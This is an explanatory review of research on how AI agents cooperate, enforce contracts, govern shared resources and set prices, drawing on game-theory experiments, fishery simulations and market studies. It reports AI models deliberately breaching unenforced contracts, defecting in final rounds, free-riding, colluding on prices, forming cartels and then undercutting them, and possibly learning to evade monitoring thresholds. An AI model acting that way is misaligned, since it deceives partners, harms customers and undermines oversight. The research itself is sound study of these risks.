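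The results may differ from CoopEval's because the agents received gossip that included a judgement, rather than a record of moves that each agent had to judge for itself. Zhu and colleagues found that a simple good-or-bad signal couldn't fully replace the messages, which also helped agents agree on what counted as acceptable. That agreement resembles the shared classification of wrongdoing in Hadfield and Weingast's model of law, and Hadfield also co-authored the gossip study. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work in which well-known reputation rules could become unstable once agents had different private information about one another. Public gossip reduces that problem by giving everyone the same messages.

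### When the last round is known

Repetition needs no enforcer and did far better than reputation in CoopEval, but it requires the same partners to meet again. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) supports the finding. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, models could talk to each other and didn't know when the game would end, and they cooperated about 89% to 95% of the time through round 15.

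*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and told them which round they were in. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano only 1.5%. Some models cooperated to the end, but Gemini 3 Pro cooperated through round nine and defected in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. An average over several models can therefore be a poor guide to how a particular partner will behave.

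*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, and found that a partner's strategy tended to influence them more than it influenced models without reasoning. Direct reciprocity suits models that respond to how a partner plays, as long as they expect another round.

### Contracts without an enforcer

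CoopEval's software collected every payment automatically, so a model that signed a contract couldn't break it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts that nothing forced the models to keep. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played the supplier or the customer in an 11-week catering contract, with payments and deliveries in alternating weeks. The models had instructions to maximise their own gain.

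When their partner kept the contract until they broke it, the models defected in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the worst record as the buyer. It typically withheld the final payment once it had all the food, since at that point it was in the same position as a player in a known last round. Defecting raised its payoff to only about 6% above that of a program that kept its promises.

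The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficult terms don't explain these breaches. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed about 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' as deliberate. In one game, a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered as agreed at first but stopped once the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients.

Telling the models not to breach first, or that they would deal with the same party again, cut the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1% but also reduced their earnings. Developers could make agents more trustworthy with a simple instruction, but Sajja and colleagues point out that an owner who profits from breaches has a reason to encourage them. They conclude that reliable contracts between agents will need real institutional incentives.

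### Whether enforcement by code is law

A CoopEval contract is closest to the part of human-style law that enforces private agreements. The players write a rule that binds only those who sign, and a third party, the game's software, takes points from anyone who breaks it. No recognised authority makes public rules for everyone. A mediator is further from law, because it acts for its clients and doesn't fine anyone.

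In both cases, the vote picks the rule and the software ensures that promises are kept. Disputes never arise, because the software records exactly which move each player made. It would be much harder to write a program to determine whether a café's tables wobbled on delivery or only after a month on an uneven floor.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) compared contracts written in code with contracts written in ordinary language in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two copies of a model crossed a board by giving up a coloured chip for each square. On some boards, each copy needed two chips from the other to reach the goal. The copies could promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but they could also break those promises.

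For a contract in code, the players negotiated terms, a separate model turned them into a program, and both players had to accept it. The program then transferred the chips. For a contract in ordinary language, a judge model reread the whole negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move. Both players reached the goal 79% of the time with code contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with ordinary-language contracts.

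Code's advantage over judges partly reflects how much the players traded after agreeing a contract. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few for both players to finish, so the players still had to trade. Those with contracts in ordinary language proposed less than half as many further trades as those with contracts in code, often because they treated the contract as enough. The six models were also older, and most played each board only once. Wyse and colleagues expect code to do less well where the parties can't foresee every outcome, which is where a judge would be most useful.

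Code also needs someone who can enforce it. In these simulations, the software could always collect because the points and chips existed only inside it. For working AI systems, *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes automatically shutting down any agent that exceeds its budget or another limit. It notes that agents often exist for a single task, so punishing them afterwards is pointless. A company can enforce such limits on agents that run on its own computers, but the carpenter can't shut down the café owner's agent. She would need him to place a deposit with someone they both trusted.

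The results therefore support the idea that AI agents could make binding agreements without courts, but not that they could do so without an enforcer. An automatic enforcer may also lack a court's discretion to refuse to enforce a price-fixing contract. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could help agents collude against others.

CoopEval's games are also much simpler than real trade. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market with 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it, but a trading partner could take the goods and send nothing back.

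Ng and Shen compared eight arrangements over 200 rounds while adding disruptive agents. These included reputation scores, contracts, penalties that agents paid to impose, and a procedure for filing complaints. Mediators that the agents had designed and voted on did best. They then repeatedly rewrote the disruptive agents' instructions to find more damaging attacks. The most damaging attack they found reduced the honest agents' gains by 13.3%, and the market kept working. But the simulation's software ran the mediator, so the attackers couldn't bribe it or break into it.

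## Language models that share a resource and choose their own rules

Contracts and mediators worked in simulated markets because software carried them out. Some human communities have managed shared resources for generations without such an outside enforcer. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of farmers, herders and fishers who shared irrigation canals, pastures and fishing grounds under rules they made themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she used these cases to argue that a shared resource can survive without a government or private owner in charge of it.

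At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers used to fight over the best fishing spots. Their cooperative then listed the local fishers and the spots. Each fisher drew lots for a starting place and moved one place along every day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. A fisher who found someone else in his spot had a strong reason to object, so nobody had to pay for inspectors. The law still had a minor role, since the fishers left a copy of the list with the mayor and the local police.

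Ostrom looked for features shared by long-lasting arrangements and called them design principles. Clear boundaries define who may use the resource. Monitoring means that the users, or people who answer to them, watch what everyone takes. Graduated sanctions start small and grow with repeated offences, so a single mistake doesn't end cooperation the way permanent retaliation would.

### A lake shared by five agents

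In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) put language models in a similar position with a simulation called GovSim. Five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish die out. Otherwise the simulation runs for 12 months.

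If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so the fish can last indefinitely. If each catches 12, only 40 remain, and they grow to 80. Another month at 12 each leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents catch all of them. Each agent's total is 32 tons, compared with 120 from a year at 10.

An agent can still gain by overfishing a little. If it takes 15 tons while the others take 10 each, the remaining 45 tons grow only to 90. To let the lake recover, the five agents have to catch 40 tons the next month instead of 50. If they share that cut equally, each gives up 2 tons, which leaves the overfisher 3 tons ahead and everyone else 2 behind.

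Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and two equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for 12 months in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo at 40%. Most of the others never succeeded, and several used up the resource in the first month.

When the more successful models could not communicate, they overused the resource by 22% more. In their conversations, the agents mostly shared information and negotiated limits. Only about 1% of what they said excused or punished someone's behaviour.

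GovSim supplied two of the features that Ostrom found in lasting arrangements. The group had a fixed membership, and the software published every catch. But the agents could punish one another only with criticism. Piatti and colleagues showed the effect by giving groups of GPT-4o agents three months to settle on a norm, then adding a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell to 33.3%, and the average catch per agent fell by almost half. In one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

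The researchers also tried a prompt based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating the sustainable catch and warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more. On average, groups lasted four months longer. The agents also no longer had to calculate the sustainable catch themselves, which may have helped more than the moral reasoning. In a separate test, models choosing a catch on their own picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time.

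### Agents that write their own laws

The GovSim results are dated, since all the models are from 2024 or earlier. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of the fishery. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that catches less has to draw on its savings, and it drops out for good when they run out.

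In 52.5% of runs with a lake that could comfortably feed everyone, groups completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving. That figure can't be compared directly with GovSim's 53.3%, because GovSim's agents couldn't starve. The result shows that newer models don't reliably look after a shared resource, although several of the eight models are small, cheap versions and none is among the strongest now available.

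Rehm then let the agents make laws. After each harvest, they discussed what to do and could propose a law written as a short computer program. A law could limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member. The software tested each proposal and showed the agents a preview of its effects. If a majority approved, the software carried out the law every round.

With lawmaking, the share of runs without starvation rose to 75%. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

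Laws helped much less when food was scarce. In the hardest version, the lake shrinks until it yields 28 units per round, enough for four agents but not five. Groups avoided starvation in 2.5% of runs with lawmaking and in none without it. The agents proposed expelling members, but these proposals rarely passed. Across all versions of the lake, 16.9% of proposed laws would have expelled someone whom the preview named, and only 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits.

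The proposed expulsion laws also often would have removed more agents than necessary. Expelling one agent would have reduced the group's needs to what the shrunken lake could supply, but 91 of the 118 proposals in this version that named agents to expel would have removed at least two at once. Only one of the 91 passed.

Agents were far more willing to expel someone when they didn't yet know whom. Rehm took one expulsion law from a run and changed when it would apply. When it applied immediately, so that the preview named the victim, 8.3% of votes were in favour, compared with 54.7% when it would apply only in a later round and the preview named nobody. Most voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they hadn't overlooked it. People also find it easier to accept a general law before they know whom it will hurt.

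Letting the agents reason at length before proposing laws and voting raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all 11 successful groups expelled members. Separately, giving the group 100 units in a common treasury also raised the share from 2.5% to 27.5%. In this case, ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members by sharing out the reserve.

These agents could change the rules that bound them, which is another of Ostrom's design principles. But Rehm had supplied the list of what a law could do, including fines and expulsion, and the software detected every breach and collected every fine. The fishers at Alanya did that work themselves. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can agree on a law, but not whether they would take on the work of enforcing one.

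### Paying to punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents have to pay for enforcement. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents choose between a group whose members can reward and punish one another and a group whose members can't. Each agent then gets 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group. The software multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the group's members.

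Suppose all seven agents join the same group. An agent that contributes 20 tokens gets back about 4.6 from its own contribution, so it is about 15.4 tokens worse off than if it had kept them. Yet each agent ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes 20, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

Members of the sanctioning group can then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target. If the other six members each spend one token punishing a free-rider, the free-rider loses 18 tokens, which is more than the 15.4 it gained by not contributing. But each member keeps more tokens if it leaves the punishing to the other five. Counting the extra 20 tokens, an agent gets 52 per round if everyone contributes fully and 40 if nobody contributes, as long as nobody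 is punished.

The agents couldn't talk, and the software gave them new names each round, so they couldn't build a reputation. The instructions didn't tell them what to aim for. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared four ordinary chat models with five versions of OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They took the figures for people from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, partly from its final rounds. A free-rider here is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer:

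| | Average contribution | Chose sanctioning group | Free-riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 18.3 | 92.9% | near 0% | 1.66 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
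| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

The chat models became more cooperative over time and stayed that way. Agents running on o1-mini left the sanctioning group and ended up contributing nothing. At low or medium reasoning effort, o3-mini kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened. At high effort, it swung between cooperating and defecting, as did o1-preview.

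Free-riding was common in only three of the five reasoning models, and two of those three results each come from a single run. Punishment didn't guarantee a good outcome. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more than half its tokens but earned only 36.95 per round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Each punishment token takes one token from the punisher and three from the target, so a group can easily lose more to punishment than it gains from cooperation.

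### Whether reasoning makes models selfish

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reports the same tendency in a simpler game. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them in a pot, which the software doubles and divides equally among the four. In 100 one-off games, GPT-4o contributed 96 times, while o1, which reasons before answering, contributed only 20 times. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed every time, but the version that reasons first contributed only twice.

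Li and Shirado also tested the effect of reasoning within a single model, which is more informative than comparing two models that can differ in many other ways. When they made GPT-4o work through 15 steps before answering, it contributed 33% of the time instead of 96%.

Reasoning doesn't have this effect on every model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 games without extended thinking and in 93 with it. Cooperation also depends on the game. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model that cooperated well in the game with sanctions, contributed in only 23 of these one-off games.

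Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of only o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more by free-riding on the contributions of its GPT-4o partners, who gradually contributed less. A company choosing a model for its own benefit might therefore pick the one that free-rides, even though everyone would earn more if no one picked it.

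Keeping the points is a selfish player's best choice in a one-off game, so that choice doesn't show that these models reason badly. In Rehm's fishery, reasoning had the opposite effect and helped groups survive, probably because agents could pass laws that bound everyone. The results fit those of CoopEval, in which most models cooperated only when a mechanism made it worthwhile.

### An economy with few instructions

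In all these experiments, the researchers chose the dilemma. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, gave agents a more open world to see which economic relations would arise without instructions to trade, lend or cooperate. They ran 24 worlds, each with six agents using GPT or DeepSeek models, for up to 25 days. Every agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day to keep going, plus a small amount each time it called the model. An agent that earned and received no energy would run out by day 13.

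Agents could earn energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Each day had only three puzzles, and agents needed an assignment to work on them. The agents could send messages, give one another energy, vote and stand for office.

Zhang and Shang first ran one extra world in which the agents had no work to do. The agents talked, held elections and chose how much to draw from a public supply, but none gave energy to another. A single world is weak evidence, but it suggests that agents don't necessarily trade just because they can.

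Once there was work, agents made gifts and loans, with 86 transfers in the 12 main worlds. Some transfers kept another agent alive by giving it energy when it had too little for the next day's charge. Candidates also promised puzzles to agents who voted for them. One candidate promised a supporter a puzzle, won the election and gave all three puzzles to others. It later admitted to the supporter that it had broken its promise. In other cases, an agent that admitted a failure stayed out of the next election.

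These habits weren't universal, since two of the 12 worlds had no transfers. The gifts also didn't secure the agents' survival. Across the 12 worlds, agents were active for less than half the days they could have been. None of the relations that Zhang and Shang counted was a rule with a penalty. Agents made promises and sometimes apologised for breaking them, but the nearest thing to a sanction was an agent's own decision not to stand again.

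Elections mattered mainly when the winner controlled who got the puzzles. In half the main worlds, the elected leader assigned them, and in the other half, the software assigned them at random. Letting leaders assign puzzles made access to work and energy more unequal, partly because leaders assigned puzzles to themselves. But it also reduced the number of days on which work went unassigned and shortened the longest period any agent went without work.

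Zhang and Shang then made energy symbolic in four worlds, so that running out had no effect. Transfers fell to one, from 41 in the matching worlds, and agents stopped giving gifts to keep one another going. They still competed for work, even though their survival no longer depended on it, with 89 contested elections and 36 promises of puzzles.

### The case for designing the rules

In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) argues that the safety of groups of agents depends partly on the institutions that people build around them. Someone has to tell agents the rules, record who may do what, and block forbidden actions.

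Agents that try to help the whole group may still divide a resource inefficiently. In one experiment, four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and each could see what all four needed. Each submitted one request, and if the total was above 100, the software cut every request in proportion. When GPT-4.1 Mini agents were told to maximise their own payoff, the division was 99.7% efficient. When they were told to maximise the group's total, efficiency fell to 82.5%, because some requested enough to cover other agents' needs as well as their own. Adding a limit of 30 units per agent, which the agents couldn't see, raised efficiency from 82.5% to 95.8%.

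Abdullah X noticed this only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis. The model is also old. Still, the observation illustrates that agents with a common goal may need a rule about who does what, as the two drivers on the empty road did.

The wording of a rule can also change behaviour. When agents could see the 30-unit limit, a few more of those that needed less asked for exactly 30. Among agents trying to help the whole group, the number rose from 2 in 256 to 16 in 256. After the experimenter added an instruction to request only what the task needed, none asked for exactly 30.

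Enforcement also depends on good records. In a separate experiment, software that checked only a document's current label let forbidden transfers through in 22 of 384 runs, because an agent could relabel the document first. Software that tracked the original permission let none through.

Zhang and Shang's software ran the elections, recorded the balances, checked the work and carried out every transfer. The agents decided what to do with these powers, much as people do within a legal system they didn't write. The study therefore gives less support than it may seem to for the opposite view, that agents can organise themselves. Both works support the idea that order among agents depends heavily on which rights the software enforces. Neither tests whether agents could build that software and get others to accept it.

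### Invented or recalled

Agents that write their own rules may be repeating rules they have read. Language models learn from human text, which includes economics textbooks, accounts of elections and probably many retellings of the overfished lake story. A model that proposes a catch limit could be solving the problem or recalling the standard answer.

Researchers can disguise the situation to make recall harder. Li and Shirado didn't tell the models that their game would repeat, partly because the models might have learned in training that cooperation works well in repeated games. Zhang and Shang replaced political words with neutral symbols in four worlds, and agents sought office at least as often as before, so the word "election" wasn't what prompted them to stand. But a model could still recognise an election from its candidates, votes and winner, just as most models in Barrie and Törnberg's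 test recognised a coordination game from its rules.

Another way to test for copying is to look for differences between models and people. In the game with sanctions, people punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. Models that were reproducing the published results of such experiments should have done the same as people. This counts against the simplest form of copying, but it doesn't show that the models invented their approach. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes models generous, and the same training could make them prefer rewarding to punishing.

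Agents in the worlds with symbolic energy also stopped supporting one another when support became useless. They would probably have continued if they had been acting out a remembered story about a struggling community. They seem to have adapted their behaviour to the stakes, though they may have learned to do that from human writing too, which contains plenty of advice on it.

Some behaviour looks inherited from human law. When Rehm told voters that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which existed, support for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points. Telling them that the expelled agent would die reduced support by only 10 points. This could reflect a concern for fair procedure that the models learned from legal writing, or the voters may simply have been obeying a rule they had been given.

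Situations without a human precedent would make a better test. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) argues that human institutions suit beings who can't copy their skills and who remain one person. Software agents don't have these limits, so other institutions might suit them. Suppose an agent that plans delivery routes makes a copy of itself. The copy could be a new business that keeps its own earnings. The original could instead own the copy's skill and collect the payment for its work. Or the two could share one duty to the customer, which either could fulfil and be paid for.

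Gurney and Morstatter simulated all three arrangements. The same work got done in the same way each time, but the arrangements differed in who owned the skill, who owed the work and who received the payment. Human law has partial precedents for the third arrangement, but a limited search found no complete one. The researchers designed these arrangements themselves, so the results show only that unfamiliar institutions can work in a simulation. If agents in such a situation came up with a workable rule that no human community had used, that would be strong evidence of invention.

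If the agents repeatedly arrived at human institutions, the result would be harder to interpret. Gurney and Morstatter think it would be the first evidence from a search that those institutions suit more than human limitations. That is convincing only if the agents didn't learn from human text, because agents that did would probably find human answers even if those institutions suited only human limitations. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, leaving writing about shared resources and elections out of one model's training data, and compare the rules they make, but removing every trace of such ideas from a large body of text would be very difficult. It is easier to study programs that learn only from the profits their own actions bring, not from text.

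## Learning programs that keep prices high without an agreement

Some pricing programs start with no knowledge of markets and learn only from the profits they earn. If two of them exchange no messages and have no instructions to cooperate, they can only learn to cooperate by trial and error. Economists study this possibility because cooperation between sellers usually means high prices.

### What trial and error teaches in the prisoner's dilemma

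In Q-learning, a simple learning method, a program keeps a table that estimates how much each action will earn in the long run. After each round, the program moves the estimate for the action it just took closer to the result. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, in case its estimates are wrong.

Suppose the carpenter and the café owner let two such programs handle the exchange of parcels, and neither remembers earlier rounds. Defecting still earns 1 more whatever the other program does, so both usually learn to defect. Researchers call such programs independent learners, because each treats the other as part of its environment. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that independent learners frequently end up defecting against each other. However, *Learning to Charge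 More* (2025) cites a result by Dolgopolov that programs without memory can cooperate under one method of experimenting, but only if they learn fast enough.

A program that remembers the last round can estimate separately which action is best after each outcome. If its partner cooperates only when both cooperated last time, cheating loses the program more than it gains, as in repeated trade, provided the program gives each round more than half the weight of the one before. The program can learn this from experience.

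A program can learn to cooperate only if its partner already punishes cheating. While both programs are choosing at random, neither punishes anything, so cheating is the best response. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) gives this as a reason cooperation takes so long to learn. The programs have to experiment enough to discover good actions, but also act on their estimates often enough for each to learn how the other responds.

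### Two programs that set prices

Two sellers of similar goods could each gain customers by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market.

Each unit cost 1 to supply. In a single round, two sellers who each chose the best reply to the other's price would both charge about 1.47, the competitive price in this market. A monopolist owning both firms would charge a little over 1.9. The programs chose from 15 prices covering this range and remembered both prices from the previous round. Each program therefore had to learn 3,375 estimates, one for each of the 15 prices in each of 225 possible situations.

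Calvano and colleagues measured the profit gain on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. They varied how quickly the programs learned and how much they experimented, and ran 1,000 simulations for each combination. The average gain was between 0.7 and 0.9 for every combination, and about 0.85 for the one they examined most closely.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program would also charge too much if it hadn't learned that a lower price was more profitable. Economists therefore often use "collusion" only for high prices that sellers maintain by rewarding and punishing one another. To check for punishment, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round and watched the other's response.

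When both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then rose gradually, and the punishment usually ended within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time and reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it by 3–4% on average. After a small forced cut, that program usually cut its price further in the next round, which makes sense if it had learned to expect a price war.

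None of the programs learned to retaliate permanently. If they had, one of them would eventually have cut its price by accident, because they kept experimenting while they learned, and this would have set off a price war that neither could easily end.

The high prices mostly disappeared when punishment was impossible or the programs gave the future little weight. Programs without memory priced almost competitively. When programs gave each round only 0.35 times the weight of the one before, the gain fell to 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could arise because the exact competitive price wasn't among the 15 options. Extra competitors made collusion harder but didn't end it, and the gain was still 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

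### Whether it would happen in real markets

These programs learn slowly. With average settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds for their behaviour to stabilise. That would take about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes, and more than 2,000 years if they changed them once a day.

Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open problem, but they note that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete. A company could also train its program in a simulation before using it, though this would help only partly because what a program learns is specific to its partner. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Better algorithms could also speed up learning. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* tested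 a more advanced kind of algorithm in the same simulated market, and some runs reached collusive prices much faster.

Other researchers suspect that some apparent collusion is just poor learning. *Learning to Charge More* cites Abada and Lambin, who attribute it to programs that don't experiment properly. Xu and Zhao (2024) argue in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* that programs without memory will eventually reach competitive prices if they experiment enough, but that this can take an extremely long time when the programs weight future profits heavily. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes work by Asker and others in which collusion fell substantially once programs had the basic information that lower prices increase sales.

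The punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed are hard to explain as poor learning. Customers pay high prices whether or not poor learning is the cause, but the cause affects how long those prices last. A company has reason to replace a program that is missing easy profits, but it lacks that reason if the program has correctly learned that price cuts are unprofitable.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* cites a study that found evidence of algorithmic collusion among German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. But firms rarely disclose how their software works, so it's difficult to tell whether the programs learned to punish price cuts or kept prices high in some other way.

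### Language models as pricing agents

A language model has learned a great deal before it sets its first price, so it may need far fewer rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent could see prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, and it could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, price wars or its competitor being a program too. The agents couldn't send each other messages.

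The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. One repeated that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other allowed risky experiments and reminded the agent that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were much higher with the version that stressed profitability, and the two firms' combined profits came close to those of a monopoly. The other version reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. This added no new information, since agents without the reminder said the same when asked. A company could therefore raise prices unintentionally by using an instruction that would look harmless to a regulator.

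One possible reason for the difference is that agents with the profitability version wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. But only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the notes mentioned price wars, so such sentences probably explain only part of the behaviour. The agents also responded to a competitor's price cut by lowering their own prices for several rounds, much as the Q-learning programs did.

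GPT-4 is now an old model, but Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2 and for markets where the two firms use different pricing agents. The simulation still has only a few sellers and no new entrants, both of which make collusion easier than in many real markets.

### Sellers that can send messages

Agents that can talk may agree on prices openly. In auctions described in a forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, three sellers could send messages, and every model tested used them to agree on minimum prices.

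Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has models run competing vending machines in a simulation. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still formed price cartels, though less than earlier models. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose price-fixing, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

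Another test had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 compete for a simulated year. They could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In TechCrunch's account, quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

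If every customer bought the cheapest drink, cutting the price from $2.15 to $2.14 would almost triple Sol's profit. Sol would make 64 cents on every sale instead of 65 cents on a third of them. The sellers had agreed on a rule, but nothing ensured that they would follow it.

These tests show what models sometimes do under pressure to win, but not how often they would do it in ordinary business. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the company's work, says that in a test of Claude Mythos Preview, agents were told that the less profitable ones would be shut down.

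### A ban on collusion, with and without enforcement

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules could stop language models from dividing a market between them. Two firms made the same two products and chose how much of each to produce. Producing more lowered the price. Each firm was controlled by a language model that saw 30 rounds of market history and kept notes, but couldn't message the other firm's model.

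Dividing the market can be profitable. Suppose firm 1 can make product A for $40 and product B for $50, firm 2 has the opposite costs, and the price of each product is $100 minus the number of units sold. In the one-round equilibrium, each firm makes about 23 units of its cheaper product and 13 of the other. Prices are about $63, and each firm earns $722. If each firm instead makes 30 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, prices rise to $70 and each earns $900.

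Either firm could then cheat by making 10 units of the other's product, which would raise its own profit to $1,000 and cut the other's to $600. The firms are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each cooperates by leaving one product to the other.

The experiment compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions prohibited colluding, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that they might be monitored. The third had public rules and software to enforce them. The software checked for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product or both firms changing their output together. It issued a warning first, then fined offenders 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend them from the market. Firms could earn relief by diversifying their production. Every round, each firm received a notice of its own status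 and its competitor's.

Three models took part: GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two. With 15 runs for each of these six combinations, there were 90 runs per regime. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how far the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the one-round equilibrium. A complete division of the market in the example above would score 4, or "severe":

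| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average collusion score** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs scoring 3 or 4** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Average total profit** | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban had no reliable effect. It lowered the average score for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60. Monitoring and sanctions produced the lowest score for all six combinations.

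Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference by incentives. Collusion stops being profitable when the chance of a penalty, multiplied by its size, is at least as large as the extra profit. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra $178 per round, and a 35% fine on $900 is $315. If that fine were the only penalty, the software would have to impose it in at least 56% of rounds to cancel the extra profit. With a 75% fine, 26% of rounds would be enough.

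The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. So the threat of punishment alone was seldom enough to keep the firms within the rules from the start.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. Firms under the third regime also received regular feedback and specific advice to diversify, while firms under the written ban received neither. A fourth regime with the feedback and advice but no fines would have shown how much the fines added. The software also monitored the same kinds of specialisation and dominance the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms could improve their scores by avoiding whatever triggered a fine. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to get around fixed thresholds.

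The collusion score is also an imperfect measure of harm to customers, because when two firms have different costs, fierce competition, like collusion, can leave each product to the firm that makes it more cheaply. Total profit was 16% lower with sanctions than with no rules, but that is partly due to the fines.

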